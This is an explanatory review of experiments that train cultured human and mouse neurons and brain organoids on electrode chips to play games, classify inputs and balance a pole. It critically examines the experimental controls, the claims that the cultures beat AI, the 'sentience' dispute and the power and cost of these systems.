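Researchers can test many decoders on one recording, but they have to test each encoder on live tissue in real time, and each test may alter the tissue used for the next. The number of possible encoders is also enormous. Zhou and colleagues considered only rate encoding and varied six settings: the lowest and highest pulse rates, the strength and width of the pulses, and two settings for the pace of the game. Three or four values for each setting made 1,296 combinations. Testing them on 26 cultures took more than 4,000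 hours, and 12 combinations consistently produced learning.

The placement of the input and output regions also matters. The team first put the input region on one side of the chip and the output regions on the other, but the neurons covered the chip unevenly, which biased the results. They later moved the input to the centre, at an equal distance from all three output regions.

Pulses can also carry information in their timing. Schottlender, Volkova and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Encoding Strategies for Closed-Loop Classification in Biological Neural Networks*, compared four encodings on a single culture at Cortical Labs. They shrank images of handwritten zeros and ones to 16 pixels and assigned an electrode to each pixel. Depending on the encoding, a brighter pixel meant a higher pulse rate, a different gap between the pulses in a short burst, an earlier pulse, or a shift relative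 to a repeating cycle. Bursts gave the best result, but the team ran 55 sessions with bursts and one to ten with each of the others. They report only the best session for each encoding, which favours the one with the most attempts. They also had to avoid electrodes where the signal drifted or drowned out the rest.

### Training the readout or training the tissue

One way to use the tissue is reservoir computing, in which engineers train only the decoder, or readout. *Engineering brain organoids for functional validation and translational applications* describes one example, Brainoware, a human brain organoid on a dense electrode array. Researchers have applied it to speech recognition and to predicting the output of equations. Each input produces a different pattern of activity in the organoid. The simplest readout multiplies the activity at each electrode by a weight and adds the results,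 and training means finding the weights that give the right answers.

The tissue combines inputs in complicated ways and holds a trace of recent ones, which a simple readout cannot do alone. To find out how much this helps, researchers can train the same readout directly on the raw input and compare the scores. If the tissue changes, the readout becomes less accurate because it was fitted to the old responses. Schottlender and colleagues note in their survey of the field that several common methods of analysing spikes need periodic retraining for this reason.

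Closed-loop learning depends on such changes because the encoder and decoder stay fixed, so performance can improve only if the tissue begins to respond differently. Zhou and colleagues' layout makes this a fairly strict test. All the central electrodes pulse at the same rate, so the input gives no direction, and the culture has to respond to different rates with activity in different places. The team also replayed the game on chips that held fluid but no cells, and reanalysed their best recordings with the output regions shuffled. On average, neither control showed the improvement seen with living cultures and the correct regions. The changes during a run therefore came from the cells, although software also did some of the optimisation by searching through 1,296 combinations.

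The experiment with handwritten digits falls between the two approaches. Schottlender and colleagues first trained a decoder on the culture's responses without feedback, then froze the decoder and gave the culture feedback on each answer. The best configuration was 91.9% accurate before feedback and 95.6% accurate with it, so learning in the tissue can account for at most 3.7 percentage points. The 91.9% is also weak evidence of the cells' abilities, because simple software can easily tell zeros from ones without any tissue. It mainly shows that the culture's responses preserved the information needed to tell the digits apart.

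Without controls like these, a rising score is weak evidence of learning. *Goal-Directed Learning in Cortical Organoids*, by Robbins, Schweiger and colleagues, mentions a study in which a nonliving hydrogel, connected electrically to a version of Pong, also appeared to learn.

### Rewarding neurons with predictable signals

A culture of neurons has no built-in preference for food in a simulated grid, so experimenters have to find a signal that changes its behaviour in the way they want. The 2022 Pong experiment did this by varying how predictable the stimulation was. When the paddle hit the ball, all the electrodes pulsed together 100 times per second for a tenth of a second. When it missed, the culture received four seconds of unpredictable stimulation.

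The reasoning comes from the free energy principle, developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, who worked on the experiment. It holds that any self-organising system that stays distinct from its surroundings tends to reduce the surprise in its inputs. The surprise of an input o is −ln p(o), where p(o) is the probability of that input under the system's internal model. A system cannot calculate surprise directly, but it can reduce a related quantity, called variational free energy, which is never smaller than the surprise. It does this by improving its model or by acting on the world to make its inputs more predictable. If neurons work this way, a culture that receives noise after every miss should shift towards firing patterns that produce hits.

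*In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* tested this by comparing three conditions. Some cultures received the signals described above, some received a silent pause after a miss, and some received no feedback, with the ball bouncing and play continuing after a miss. Only the first group improved significantly over time, as the theory predicts. The results from the silent condition fit the theory less well. Cultures in that condition did better than those without feedback, and their firing became more disordered after a pause than other cultures' firing did after random stimulation. A pause is not an obvious source of surprise, although the ball did restart in a random direction afterwards.

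*Experimental validation of the free-energy principle with in vitro neural networks* also supports the theory. It found that rat neurons adapted to patterns of pulses in several of the ways the theory predicts. But those neurons could not influence the pulses they received, so the experiment tested whether cultures model their inputs, not whether they act to avoid surprise, which the Pong feedback also requires.

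### Training pulses and dopamine

Stimulation can change a network even if the free energy principle is wrong. Synapses grow stronger or weaker depending on the order in which the neurons on either side fire. *Opportunities and Challenges of Brain-on-a-Chip Interfaces* cites work in which paired pulses at 10 per second produced both lasting strengthening and lasting weakening. An experimenter can therefore look for pulses that push the network towards the desired behaviour.

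*Shaping Embodied Neural Networks for Adaptive Goal-directed Behavior* tried this in a simulated network in 2008. Patterned pulses trained the network, and random background pulses helped it keep what it had learned. The Pong experiment and the work of Zhou and colleagues use random stimulation for nearly the opposite purpose, to disrupt a culture's unsuccessful responses. The strength and timing of the pulses differ, but nobody has a settled account of how random stimulation affects a culture.

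Robbins and colleagues trained mouse organoids to balance a virtual pole on a moving cart. They first stimulated individual neurons to find out which others responded within 18 milliseconds. They used the results to choose two neurons to receive the angle of the pole, two to control the cart, and between 5 and 12 others for training. Training pulses came only after the pole had fallen, and only if average performance over the last five attempts was below that over the last twenty. A reinforcement learning algorithm chose which pair of neurons to stimulate, favouring pairs that had led to better results before. This worked better than random pulses. The improvement was partly due to the algorithm, which learned how to train the organoid, but the signals that balanced the pole still had to pass through the tissue.

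FinalSpark has experimented with dopamine, which the brain uses to signal reward. Its engineers add dopamine to the fluid with each molecule held inactive by a chemical cage that ultraviolet light can break. In one test, software released dopamine whenever a fixed stimulus produced more spikes than before. The number of spikes rose over five hours, but Jordan and colleagues concede that a single experiment cannot show that dopamine was the cause. More generally, Robbins and colleagues argue that learning from dopamine in a living brain depends on circuits across several regions, and tissue in a dish often lacks them.

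### Flat cultures and organoids

Most experiments use flat cultures. The cells lie close to both the electrodes and the nutrient fluid, and researchers can spread them over the whole chip. But the neurons connect more or less at random, with little of the brain's structure. Some groups grow them in separate, linked compartments. According to the survey by Schottlender and colleagues, this makes their responses more repeatable but less flexible.

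Organoids resemble brain tissue more closely than flat cultures do. Their neurons connect in three dimensions, and FinalSpark's also contain two kinds of support cell, according to *Encoding tactile stimuli for Braille recognition with organoids*. They are harder to reach with electrodes, because a flat array touches only the underside. FinalSpark places eight electrodes, 200 micrometres apart, under a ball about 500 micrometres wide. Scientific American's *These Living Computers Are Made from Human Neurons* reports 10,000 neurons in each ball, which is 1,250 per electrode. The flat cultures of Zhou and colleagues have even more, about 3,300 per electrode. In both systems, experimenters can control and observe the tissue only coarsely.

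### The CL1 and the Neuroplatform

The CL1, from Cortical Labs, combines the chip, the life support and a computer in one box. Customers can buy a unit or run Python code on one in Melbourne. Brett Kagan, the company's chief scientific officer, is quoted in Live Science's *World's first computer that combines human brain with silicon now available* as saying that the life support filters waste, controls the temperature, mixes gases and pumps fluid around the cells. The automation is not yet complete, as staff in the navigation study changed the fluid by hand every day for 17 of the 26 cultures.

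FinalSpark's Neuroplatform is a laboratory installation in Vevey, Switzerland. Staff grow the organoids on a shaking platform for about 12 weeks, then place them on the electrodes by hand. Each organoid sits on a porous membrane with nutrient fluid flowing underneath. A thin film of fluid separates its top from the moist air of the incubator. This setup removes the need for a sticky coating and makes the organoids less likely to come loose. Pumps renew the fluid automatically, and cameras below the chips monitor for bubbles, leaks and changes in acidity.

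| | CL1 | Neuroplatform |
|---|---|---|
| Tissue | Usually a flat culture of human neurons | Human forebrain organoids |
| Neurons | 200,000 to 800,000 per unit | About 10,000 per organoid |
| Electrodes | 64 per unit, about 60 of them usable | 8 per organoid, 32 per array |
| Arrays | 1 per unit | 4, with 4 organoids on each |
| Ways to stimulate | Electrical pulses | Electrical pulses and chemicals released by light |
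| Life support | Inside the unit | Incubator with separate pumps |

The number of neurons in a CL1 is uncertain. Zhou and colleagues placed 200,000 on each chip, while the study of handwritten digits reports 800,000. The survey, by mostly the same Dresden group, reports 8 million, which is probably a mistake.

Both companies have tried to use more tissue at once. In October 2026, *Living computers forge a 'hive mind' and work together to outsmart AI* (Thompson, 2026) reported that Cortical Labs had linked 15 CL1 units into a system called HIVE. The Neuroplatform holds 16 organoids, but in 2024 its software could run closed-loop training on only one of them at a time. Jordan and colleagues were rewriting the software at the time to handle up to 32 in parallel.

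## What neuron cultures and organoids have learned to do

A culture of neurons can control a machine without learning anything if its fixed responses happen to suit the task. *Shaping Embodied Neural Networks for Adaptive Goal-directed Behavior* describes some early cultures that made simulated animals avoid obstacles or follow objects in this way. DeMarse and colleagues went further with a culture that controlled the pitch and roll of a simulated aircraft and kept it steadier with practice, according to *Dissociated neuronal cultures as model systems for self-organized prediction*. Later experiments that claim learning have to show that performance improved because the tissue changed in a useful way.

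### Pong and Doom

The 2022 Pong experiment used a system called DishBrain. Eight electrodes signalled the position of the ball, and activity in other parts of the culture moved the paddle up or down. *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* compares the average rally length in the first five minutes of each 20-minute session with the average in the last fifteen, over 399 sessions. Eleven human and nine mouse cultures played 239 of these with full information and feedback. The other 160 were controls, which used chips that held only fluid, resting cultures that moved the paddle but received no signal about the ball, or a computer simulation that moved the paddle at random.

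Only the cultures that received both information and feedback improved. In the last fifteen minutes, the human and mouse cultures had longer rallies than every control group, and the human cultures did slightly better than the mouse cultures. Cells that were not neurons did not improve. In earlier pilot studies, cultures also played better when the electrodes carried more detailed information about the ball, which suggests that the neurons were responding to the signal.

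Other results are less impressive. The human cultures started out worse than the fluid-filled chips and the random simulation, so part of their improvement was catching up. At the end, they still had no more long rallies (over three hits in a row) than the fluid-filled chips or the resting cultures. The 239 sessions came from only 20 cultures, and repeated sessions with one culture are not independent evidence. Cultures with very uneven activity never did better than the controls.

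The experiment also lacked an important control, because the team did not give any cultures bursts of random stimulation at times unrelated to their play, although it recommends this for future work. The cultures stopped improving when the team removed the feedback, but this also removed the random bursts that followed each miss. Some of the improvement could therefore come from the stimulation itself, whatever the culture had just done.

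The cultures seemed to learn the game afresh in each session, and the team found no robust improvement from one day to the next. The result was never competitive as computing, since Google DeepMind's algorithms had mastered Pong many years earlier, as Scientific American noted at the time.

In 2026 neurons on Cortical Labs' hardware also played Doom, a shooting game set in a three-dimensional maze. Doom is much harder than Pong for a person, but its difficulty for the neurons depends on how much the software does. Software has to reduce the picture to a few electrical signals and translate the neurons' spikes into moves. If that software also learns during play, the score can rise with no help from the cells. Such a demonstration is evidence of learning in the neurons only if the same software does worse with a chip that has no cells, or with spikes replayed from an old recording.

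### Recognising speech, Braille and digits

Several groups have used living tissue to sort inputs into categories. The best-known example is Brainoware, which Cai and colleagues published in December 2023 (Tozer, 2024, *'Biocomputer' combines brain tissue with silicon hardware*). The researchers converted recordings of Japanese vowels into electrical pulses, stimulated an organoid with the pulses, and classified its firing rates using logistic regression, a simple statistical method. According to *Advanced Brain‐on‐a‐Chip for Wetware Computing*, the accuracy was 78.0%, plus or minus 5.2 percentage points. In a separate test, Brainoware predicted the output of a chaotic equation with a score of 0.82, where 1 is perfect.

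*Real-time sensing-integrated organoid-on-a-chip platforms* reports that accuracy on the speech task rose from about 51% to 78% after training, and that the connections within the organoid changed. This goes further than plain reservoir computing, in which the tissue does not change. But the score reflects the combined performance of the organoid and the software, and ordinary speech software does much better. The flat, rigid chip also reaches only neurons near the organoid's surface, so most of the tissue had no direct link to the task.

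The Braille experiment on FinalSpark's Neuroplatform tested whether software could identify letters from an organoid's response to touch data, without trying to teach the tissue anything. A robot arm slid a touch sensor across the 26 Braille letters, ten times at each of five depths, which gave 1,300 recordings. Software extracted the position, timing and strength of the contact from each recording and converted them into pulses for an organoid's eight electrodes. Another program counted the resulting spikes over half a second and used the count to classify the letter. *Encoding tactile stimuli for Braille recognition with organoids* reports an accuracy of 61% with one organoid and 83% with three, compared with about 4% for random guessing.

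These figures show that an organoid's responses preserve much of the information in its input, but not that the organoid helped. The pulses already contained the information, and a program could read the letter from them without any tissue. The researchers report that the three organoids handled artificial noise better than direct decoding of the pulses did. That claim is more interesting than the 83%, though a classifier designed for noisy data would be a stronger comparison. The gain from adding organoids needs no biological explanation, because three noisy readings of the same input usually give a better answer than one.

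Results on handwritten digits raise the same difficulty. In the Cortical Labs study of zeros and ones described earlier, feedback added at most 3.7 percentage points to a score that was already above 90%. Another 2026 study from the company, by Loeffler, Habibollahi and colleagues (cited by Zhou and colleagues), found that success at classifying digits depends on how the neurons are arranged, how the network behaves and how software decodes the result. Accuracy figures for different cultures are therefore hard to compare unless all three factors match.

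### Balancing a pole

Robbins and colleagues had mouse organoids try to balance a pole on a virtual cart, a task in which small errors quickly lead to failure. An attempt ended when the pole tilted more than 16 degrees. The team tested 16 organoids in 38 experiments that lasted over 125 hours in total. The organoids usually practised for 15 minutes and then rested for 45.

The team set the threshold for success by simulating controllers that moved the cart at random. The cutoff for the top 1% of results from the best of these controllers was 20.5 seconds. A practice period counted as proficient if the organoid's 90th-percentile attempt lasted longer than that. The results depended heavily on the training signal.

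| Training signal after poor performance | Practice periods | Proficient |
|---|---|---|
| None | 131 | 2.3% |
| Random choice of neurons | 68 | 4.4% |
| Chosen by the algorithm, alternating with other conditions | 92 | 22.8% |
| Chosen by the algorithm throughout | 141 | 45.4% |

*Brain organoids can be trained to solve a goal-directed task* (2026), UC Santa Cruz's announcement of the published version, compares 4.5% for random training with 46% for adaptive training. This comparison makes the algorithm look more important than the evidence supports, because the 46% comes from separate experiments that used only adaptive training and may have involved better organoids or better-chosen neurons. When the team alternated the conditions within experiments, the figures were 4.4% and 22.8%. Even this comparison is imperfect, because random training stimulated five neurons at a time and adaptive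 training only two.

The fivefold difference is still large and unlikely to be due to chance. In one experiment, adaptive training raised the balancing time from about 10 seconds to over 60. Random training also did slightly better than no training, which supports the suspicion about DishBrain that stimulation can improve performance even if its content is arbitrary. Here, though, the random pulses came only after performance had dropped, so their timing still carried some information.

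Much of the result depended on finding a suitable circuit. Experimenters picked the input and output neurons by hand, and if an organoid never kept the pole up for 10 seconds in its first practice period, they picked different ones. This raised the overall success rate, but it does not explain the differences between training methods, because it applied to all of them. How strongly an organoid's neurons drove one another before training predicted about 45% of the variation in its best performance.

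The improvement disappeared during the 45-minute rest. Over many practice periods, however, the algorithm kept track of which pairs of neurons were worth stimulating, so the longer-lasting knowledge was in the software. David Haussler, one of the project's leaders, told UC Santa Cruz that long-term learning will probably require organoids with several brain regions.

As engineering, the result is far behind existing methods, since a few lines of conventional code can balance such a pole indefinitely. It is valuable for what it shows about neural tissue. Keith Hengen, a biologist at Washington University in St. Louis who did not take part, pointed out that the organoids had no dopamine, body or sensory experience, and concluded that cortical tissue can adapt without them. The experiment supports that conclusion for periods of about 15 minutes.

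### Finding food in a grid

The navigation study by Zhou and colleagues is much larger than the others. In the first of its two stages, the team used 16 cultures to test all 1,296 combinations of settings in short games of 30 moves. Each combination ran on several cultures at once, and the team averaged the scores so that one unusual culture could not decide the outcome. The team then used a statistical model to find which settings mattered most. A moderate maximum pulse rate, between 40 and 60 per second, had the strongest effect.

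In the second stage, the researchers tested 64 combinations of the most promising values on ten new cultures, with four repetitions of each combination. Five cultures played a single game of 150 moves. The other five played five episodes of 30 moves, with two minutes of rest between episodes. The animal earned 2 points for reaching the food and lost 0.2 for hitting a wall. After other moves, its reward depended on whether the smell had become stronger.

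The best settings scored 3.6 times as much as replayed spontaneous activity in the single long game and 5.6 times as much in the five short episodes. The team also measured how often a culture made the move that matched the smell. With three possible moves, random choices would match a third of the time.

| Runs with five episodes | Episode 1 | Episode 2 | Episode 3 | Episode 4 | Episode 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
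| Best 1% | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.53 |
| Best 10% | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Worst 1% | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| No cells | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Best 1%, shuffled decoder | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.29 |

The best 1% rose from 0.39 to 0.53, with nearly all of the gain coming in the fifth episode. Over the first four episodes they averaged 0.37, close to chance. The team calls this learning, but one more episode would have helped to show whether the gain lasted.

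On the chips without cells, agreement stayed at or below 10%, so the electronics alone do not produce the improvement. A player choosing at random would agree about a third of the time, so the empty chips are useful for checking for electrical artefacts but poor for checking whether the result was luck.

The shuffled decoder is a weaker control than it looks. There are six ways to assign the three moves to the three output regions, one of them correct. Whatever the animal smells and whichever region is most active, exactly two of the six assignments turn that activity into the right move. Agreement averaged over all six is therefore always one third, regardless of what the neurons do. If the correct assignment has an agreement of *a*, the other five must average:

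(2 − *a*)/5

When *a* is 0.53, this is 0.29, which matches the table's value for the last episode. The average for the shuffled decoders has to fall whenever the true figure rises, even if the rise is a fluke, so the average adds no independent evidence.

The individual shuffles are more informative. When the team swapped the left and right regions but kept the forward region in place, about two thirds of the improvement per episode remained. The cultures had mainly learned when to move forward, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge. The reward may explain this. The strength of the smell depends only on the distance to the food, which turning on the spot does not change. A correct turn would therefore earn no reward, and the culture would receive the same random stimulation as after a mistake.

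### Choosing the best results afterwards

Zhou and colleagues selected the runs behind the figures of 0.39 and 0.53 after seeing how well the runs had done. The published fractions are consistent with a group of only about 14 runs. If a thousand cultures moved at random, the best few would still score above average, and reporting only those few would make them look skilled.

Selection probably does not explain all of the improvement. The team ranked runs by their performance over the whole game, and choosing runs with a high total should raise scores in all five episodes by similar amounts, so it does not readily explain why the last episode was better than the first. The best 10%, a larger group, also improved, from 0.35 to 0.42. This smaller gain is probably a better guide to what good settings achieve.

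The two-stage design also supports the study's findings, because values that did well in the first stage produced learning in different cultures in the second. The 12 combinations the team finally selected all use the same minimum pulse rate and the same current, and differ only in the maximum rate, the width of the pulses and the pace of the game. Combinations that had succeeded by luck would more likely be scattered over the whole range.

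But the final selection came from the second stage, with no third set of cultures to confirm it. Cultures also rested for only two minutes between combinations, so effects of earlier stimulation could carry over into later runs, as Zhou and colleagues concede. Neither control used living cultures given feedback unrelated to their moves. The study gives reasonable evidence that some cultures adapted to the task within about half an hour, but the usual size of the effect remains uncertain.

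### The comparison with a silicon learner

Zhou and colleagues also report that their cultures outperformed a deep Q-network (DQN), a standard program that uses an artificial neural network to estimate how much reward each move will bring. The cultures scored 1.18 times as much as the DQN in the single long game and 1.25 times as much over the five episodes. This is one of the few direct claims that living neurons outperformed AI on a task.

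The team prepared both the DQN and the cultures extensively for the task. It tried about 9,500 configurations of the DQN, compared with 1,296 on the cultures, and tuned them for the same short game. If each DQN configuration played 150 moves, that search took about 1.4 million moves. The search on the cultures was probably of a similar size, since 4,000 hours at 6 to 12 seconds per move comes to between 1.2 and 2.4 million moves.

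The conditions still favoured the cultures. The DQN had a single hidden layer of eight artificial neurons, started with no knowledge of the task and had 150 moves in which to learn it. It learned from each move only once, whereas programs of this type normally store their experience and go over it many times. An artificial network that starts from nothing does badly with so little data, which is why engineers rarely use one that way. When the team allowed up to 1,000 episodes, the DQN levelled off at about 0.75 of the maximum score. To match the cultures, it needed at least four times as many episodes, or at least 600 moves instead of 150.

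The experiment ended after five episodes, while the cultures were still improving, so nobody knows where they would have levelled off. Running them for 1,000 episodes would take 50 to 100 hours without rests, and their behaviour might drift in that time. A computer can simulate 30,000 moves of such a simple game in minutes. Even at a quarter of the cultures' efficiency per move, the DQN would overtake them long before they finished their first episode.

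A bigger problem for the claim is that the cultures beat the DQN, a small network, on a task that does not need a network. There are three possible signals and three possible moves, and a one-sentence rule solves the task: turn towards the smell, and go forward when it is straight ahead. A program that learns by experience could store everything it needs in a table of nine numbers, one for each pairing of signal and move. Zhou and colleagues left out such tables and fixed rules on the grounds that they do not capture the complex learning of biological and artificial networks. That is a reason to study the DQN as a model of learning, but a test of which learner does better should still include the simpler program, because an engineer would choose it.

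### Do neurons learn from fewer examples?

Supporters of wetware make the broader claim that living neurons need much less data to learn than machines do. Brett Kagan told AFP in 2022 that a machine learning algorithm needs thousands of samples to learn something, while a dog can learn a trick in two or three tries (Medical Xpress, 2022). *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures* explores this claim by comparing data from the original Pong cultures with deep reinforcement learning, the family of methods that includes the DQN.

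A dog learns a trick quickly because it can already see, hear, move its body and recognise a reward. A neuron culture has only the cellular machinery for changing synapses. Whether that machinery alone makes learning efficient is an open question, and we can't infer the answer from how quickly a dog learns.

The best argument for the claim is that the cultures changed their behaviour within minutes. In the navigation study, 150 moves produced a measurable effect, and the cultures had no programmed rule for updating their connections. If cultures could learn difficult tasks this quickly, that would be valuable wherever experience is scarce or expensive, as it is for a robot that can break things while it learns. Quick learning would matter less for problems that a computer can simulate millions of times.

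The number of examples a culture needs for a first improvement, however, is a misleading measure of efficiency when the learning does not last, because the culture has to see its examples again. Robbins and colleagues' organoids had returned to their starting performance after 45 minutes, and the Pong cultures started over each session. A program that needs four times as many moves but learns only once will have used less data by the fifth session, and what it learned can be copied any number of times.

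The number of moves is also an odd unit for comparing the two, because a move may not give both the same amount of experience. At each move in the navigation study, a DQN received one small number for the smell and one for the reward, while a culture received several seconds of pulses through many electrodes and then several more seconds of feedback.

A fair comparison between living neurons and silicon would need a task that a lookup table or a simple rule cannot solve. The silicon system should use the best method for a small amount of data, which might be a simple statistical model or a network already trained on related tasks. The living cultures should include a control group that receives the same stimulation at times unrelated to its behaviour. Researchers should choose the settings for both systems on one set of trials, then report every run from a fresh set. They should train each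 system until it stops improving and test it again the next day without further training.

None of the experiments so far meets all of these conditions. They show short-term adaptation in small networks, and the pole-balancing and navigation experiments show it with fairly careful controls. They do not show that a culture learns as efficiently as an animal or a person.

### The dispute over "sentience"

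The most prominent argument in the field has been about the word "sentience." Most people associate it with feeling, but the 2022 Pong paper, *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*, defines it as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes.

Thirty researchers objected in a letter to *Neuron*, which had published the paper. In *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish*, Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues (2023) wrote that the paper had brought enthusiastic media coverage, and that the widespread negative reaction from scientists was legitimate. According to Fierce Biotech's *Neuron, meet silicon*, they argued that the paper's use of "intelligence" and "sentience" did not rest on any established definition, and that the results were too weak for such strong conclusions. They also warned that overselling damages the credibility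 of science and could start ethical debates based on a misunderstanding.

In a reply in the same issue, *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience*, Kagan, Razi and colleagues (2023) said they had meant the word to be deflationary. The free energy principle gives ordinary words such as "surprise" narrow technical meanings. They said their definition agreed with recent work in philosophy and theoretical biology, and that comments on a draft, public since 2021, had helped them clarify it. They noted that researchers have proposed at least 71 definitions of intelligence. They accepted that their original paper had left out relevant earlier work, and suggested that future papers include glossaries until the field agrees on its terms.

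The reply is persuasive about the team's intentions but less so about the choice of word. Many people see only the title, so a definition inside the paper does little for them. The definition is also so broad that a robot with learning software might meet it, in which case the word adds nothing to saying that the cultures adapted. Kagan and colleagues cite an analysis in which less than 9% of the response to their work was negative, but that does not show that the claim is accurate. They also say little about the criticism that the results were weak, which matters more for computing than the choice of word.

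Other critics objected to the game as well as the word. The NESS (2022), a sceptics' website, called Pong essentially a metaphor, since the neurons received pulses and the researchers interpreted the response as paddle movements, but could have presented the same signals as hundreds of other games. This is true, and a useful warning against judging a culture's ability by the name of the game, but it does not affect the evidence for learning, because a program playing Pong also processes only numbers. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre, which collects scientists' comments for journalists, called the work "super cool" but described the cultures' behaviour as simple circuit responses.

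Kagan and colleagues say they took care not to oversell their research. They made no claims about cures and described more complex applications as future work. But in the original paper they suggested that a general form of biological intelligence could, in theory, arrive before artificial general intelligence, because of the efficiency and evolutionary advantages of living systems. Their results from 20 minutes of Pong do not support such a forecast.

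Some of the researchers who stand to gain most from enthusiasm about the field have tried to temper it. Thomas Hartung, who leads Johns Hopkins University's organoid intelligence work, told Fierce Biotech in 2023, when asked about running a laptop on a brain, "That's not going to happen." He and his colleagues were more interested in testing drugs and toxic chemicals, and expected to have a reproducible system for modelling learning within one or two years. They reasoned that cells from a patient with Alzheimer's disease might learn worse than healthy ones, and that a drug that restored the diseased cells' ability to learn would be worth pursuing.

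Robbins and colleagues have similar aims. According to ScienceAlert's *Scientists grew mini brains then trained them to solve an engineering problem*, Haussler said the work is meant to help scientists understand the brain and treat its diseases, not to replace computers with animal brain tissue. Haussler added that replacing computers this way would raise serious ethical issues, especially with human tissue. An organoid that learns for fifteen minutes and then forgets may already be useful for medical research, because scientists can compare how well healthy and diseased tissue learn. A computer that forgets its program every 45 minutes would need some other advantage to be useful.

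## The power, price and upkeep of a neuron computer

A CL1 draws about as much power as a human brain. Zhou and colleagues took 96,186 readings from 67 units in Cortical Labs' cloud service over two days and found a median of 22.7 watts. Nearly all readings fell between 10.6 and 25.5 watts. The company quotes about 25 watts, according to *A data centre rack running on living neurons is now operating* (Stan, 2026), and the Australian magazine Information Age gives 30.

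Landymore reports in *Staff at New Data Center Powered by Human Brain Cells* that Hon Weng Chong, the company's founder and chief executive, has also claimed that a unit needs less power than a handheld calculator. The unit needs more than that, at 22.7 watts, but the claim could be true of the cells alone. A brain averages 0.23 nanowatts per neuron (20 watts shared among 86 billion), and at that rate the 200,000 neurons in a CL1 would use 46 microwatts. Practically all of the unit's power therefore goes to the equipment around the cells.

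### What the measurement leaves out

The power readings cover the hardware that supports, stimulates and records from the culture, but not the energy used to produce it. A culture matures in an incubator for 60 days, and each watt that its share of the incubator draws during that time adds about a third of a watt to its average power over six months of use.

The culture medium contains purified growth factors and other ingredients that someone has to manufacture. Staff need a laboratory with sterile workspaces. The navigation study also used a separate server to choose which settings to test. Zhou and colleagues give no energy figures for any of these.

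The 22.7 watts therefore covers most of the recording, stimulation and digital control, but only part of the culture maintenance. *Biological-Hybrid Intelligence* (2026), a proposal for combining living tissue with AI, would count the power used by all four.

### Power per neuron

The CL1 uses 22.7 watts for 200,000 neurons, or about 113 microwatts per neuron, roughly 500,000 times the brain's figure. This comparison slightly favors the brain, because the CL1's total includes life support while the brain's 20 watts excludes the heart and lungs. Using the whole body's 100 watts instead lowers the ratio to about 100,000.

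The calculation shows how far the overhead outweighs the cells. It doesn't measure how much useful work a cultured neuron does, so the result would be just as bad if the cells performed their task very well.

It also depends on the disputed number of neurons in a unit. Slashdot's *World-First Biocomputing Platform Hits the Market*, quoting the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, gives 800,000 instead of 200,000. Chong's explanation in the interview *Living computers* suggests that the lower figure is current. The company used close to 800,000 neurons in its first paper and now typically grows about 200,000, because smaller cultures are cheaper to produce and easier to understand and replicate. If the unit draws the same power either way, that change has roughly quadrupled the overhead per neuron.

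### The cost of a brain's worth of neurons

Assembling 86 billion neurons would take about 430,000 of today's units. Together they would draw nearly 10 megawatts and cost about $15 billion at $35,000 each. TechSpot's *This $35,000 computer made of living human neurons can run Doom* (2026) reports that units bought in racks cost $20,000 each.

| | 200,000 neurons per unit | 800,000 neurons per unit |
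|---|---|---|
| Power per neuron | 113 microwatts | 28 microwatts |
| Compared with a neuron in the brain | 490,000 times | 120,000 times |
| Units needed for 86 billion neurons | 430,000 | 107,500 |
| Total power | 9.8 megawatts | 2.4 megawatts |
| Price at $35,000 per unit | $15 billion | $3.8 billion |
| Price at $20,000 per unit | $8.6 billion | $2.2 billion |

Nobody proposes to build this. It would be several hundred thousand separate cultures that could communicate only through their electrodes and ordinary computers, rather than a brain. But the example helps check the claim that neurons offer cheap, low-power computing simply because brains do.

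The same 9.8 megawatts would power about 7,000 H100s and the rest of their data centre. At full speed, the H100s would provide 14,000 times the 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second that Carlsmith thought would probably match a brain. Even if matching a brain takes 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP per second, they could match about 140 brains.

Electricity is a trivial part of the cost of a CL1. A unit running all year uses about 200 kilowatt-hours, which cost about $20 at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Zhou and colleagues compare its power use with that of a typical workstation with a graphics processor, which draws 579 to 641 watts. A CL1 cannot do all the work of such a workstation, but if it could, it would save roughly $500 of electricity a year and take nearly 70 years to earn back its price, or about 40 years at the rack price.

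### Energy per decision

In the navigation task, one choice among three moves takes 6 to 12 seconds, including feedback. At 22.7 watts, that is about 140 to 270 joules. Even the least efficient language model in the earlier comparison could write a dozen words with 140 joules. Feedback takes two thirds of the time, so a culture that had finished learning and could work without it would use 45 to 90 joules per choice. These figures depend only on the unit's power and the time taken, not on the number of neurons.

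This is the most informative of the three calculations, since it measures energy against a task. But it does not give the minimum energy neurons need to make a decision, because Zhou and colleagues set the pace of the game, and a faster protocol that worked equally well would use proportionally less. A harder problem might also take the tissue no longer than an easy one. If a few seconds of neural activity could solve a problem that takes a large computer a lot of computation, 200 joules would be a small amount of energy for the result. No experiment has found such a problem yet.

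For this task, the cells only add to the energy used. The CL1's built-in conventional computer could solve the game with a simple rule, without noticeably increasing power use.

Supporters would answer that the advantage lies in learning. Chong says in *Living computers* that biological systems sometimes need up to 5,000 times less data than reinforcement learning programs, a figure from the company's work on Pong. The navigation study found a factor of at least four. If the full 5,000 applied there, each choice by a culture would replace 5,000 by a program, but the program would still use less energy overall as long as each of its choices took less than about 0.03 joules. With that much energy, an H100 at full speed can perform nearly 40 billion operations, even counting its share of the data centre's energy use. The small DQN in the study needs a few hundred operations to learn from one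 move. Data efficiency could therefore save energy only where a program does an enormous amount of computing per example, or where collecting each example takes a lot of energy.

### Keeping the cells alive

Neurons use up the glucose and oxygen in their medium and release waste into it. According to *Design, Simulation, and Fabrication of a Hexagonal Microfluidic Platform for Culturing Neurons* (2025), an undergraduate engineering project, cultures need a pH of 7.2 to 7.4, a temperature within half a degree of 37°C, and fresh medium every two to three days. Changing the medium by hand makes the nutrient supply erratic and lets toxic waste build up between changes.

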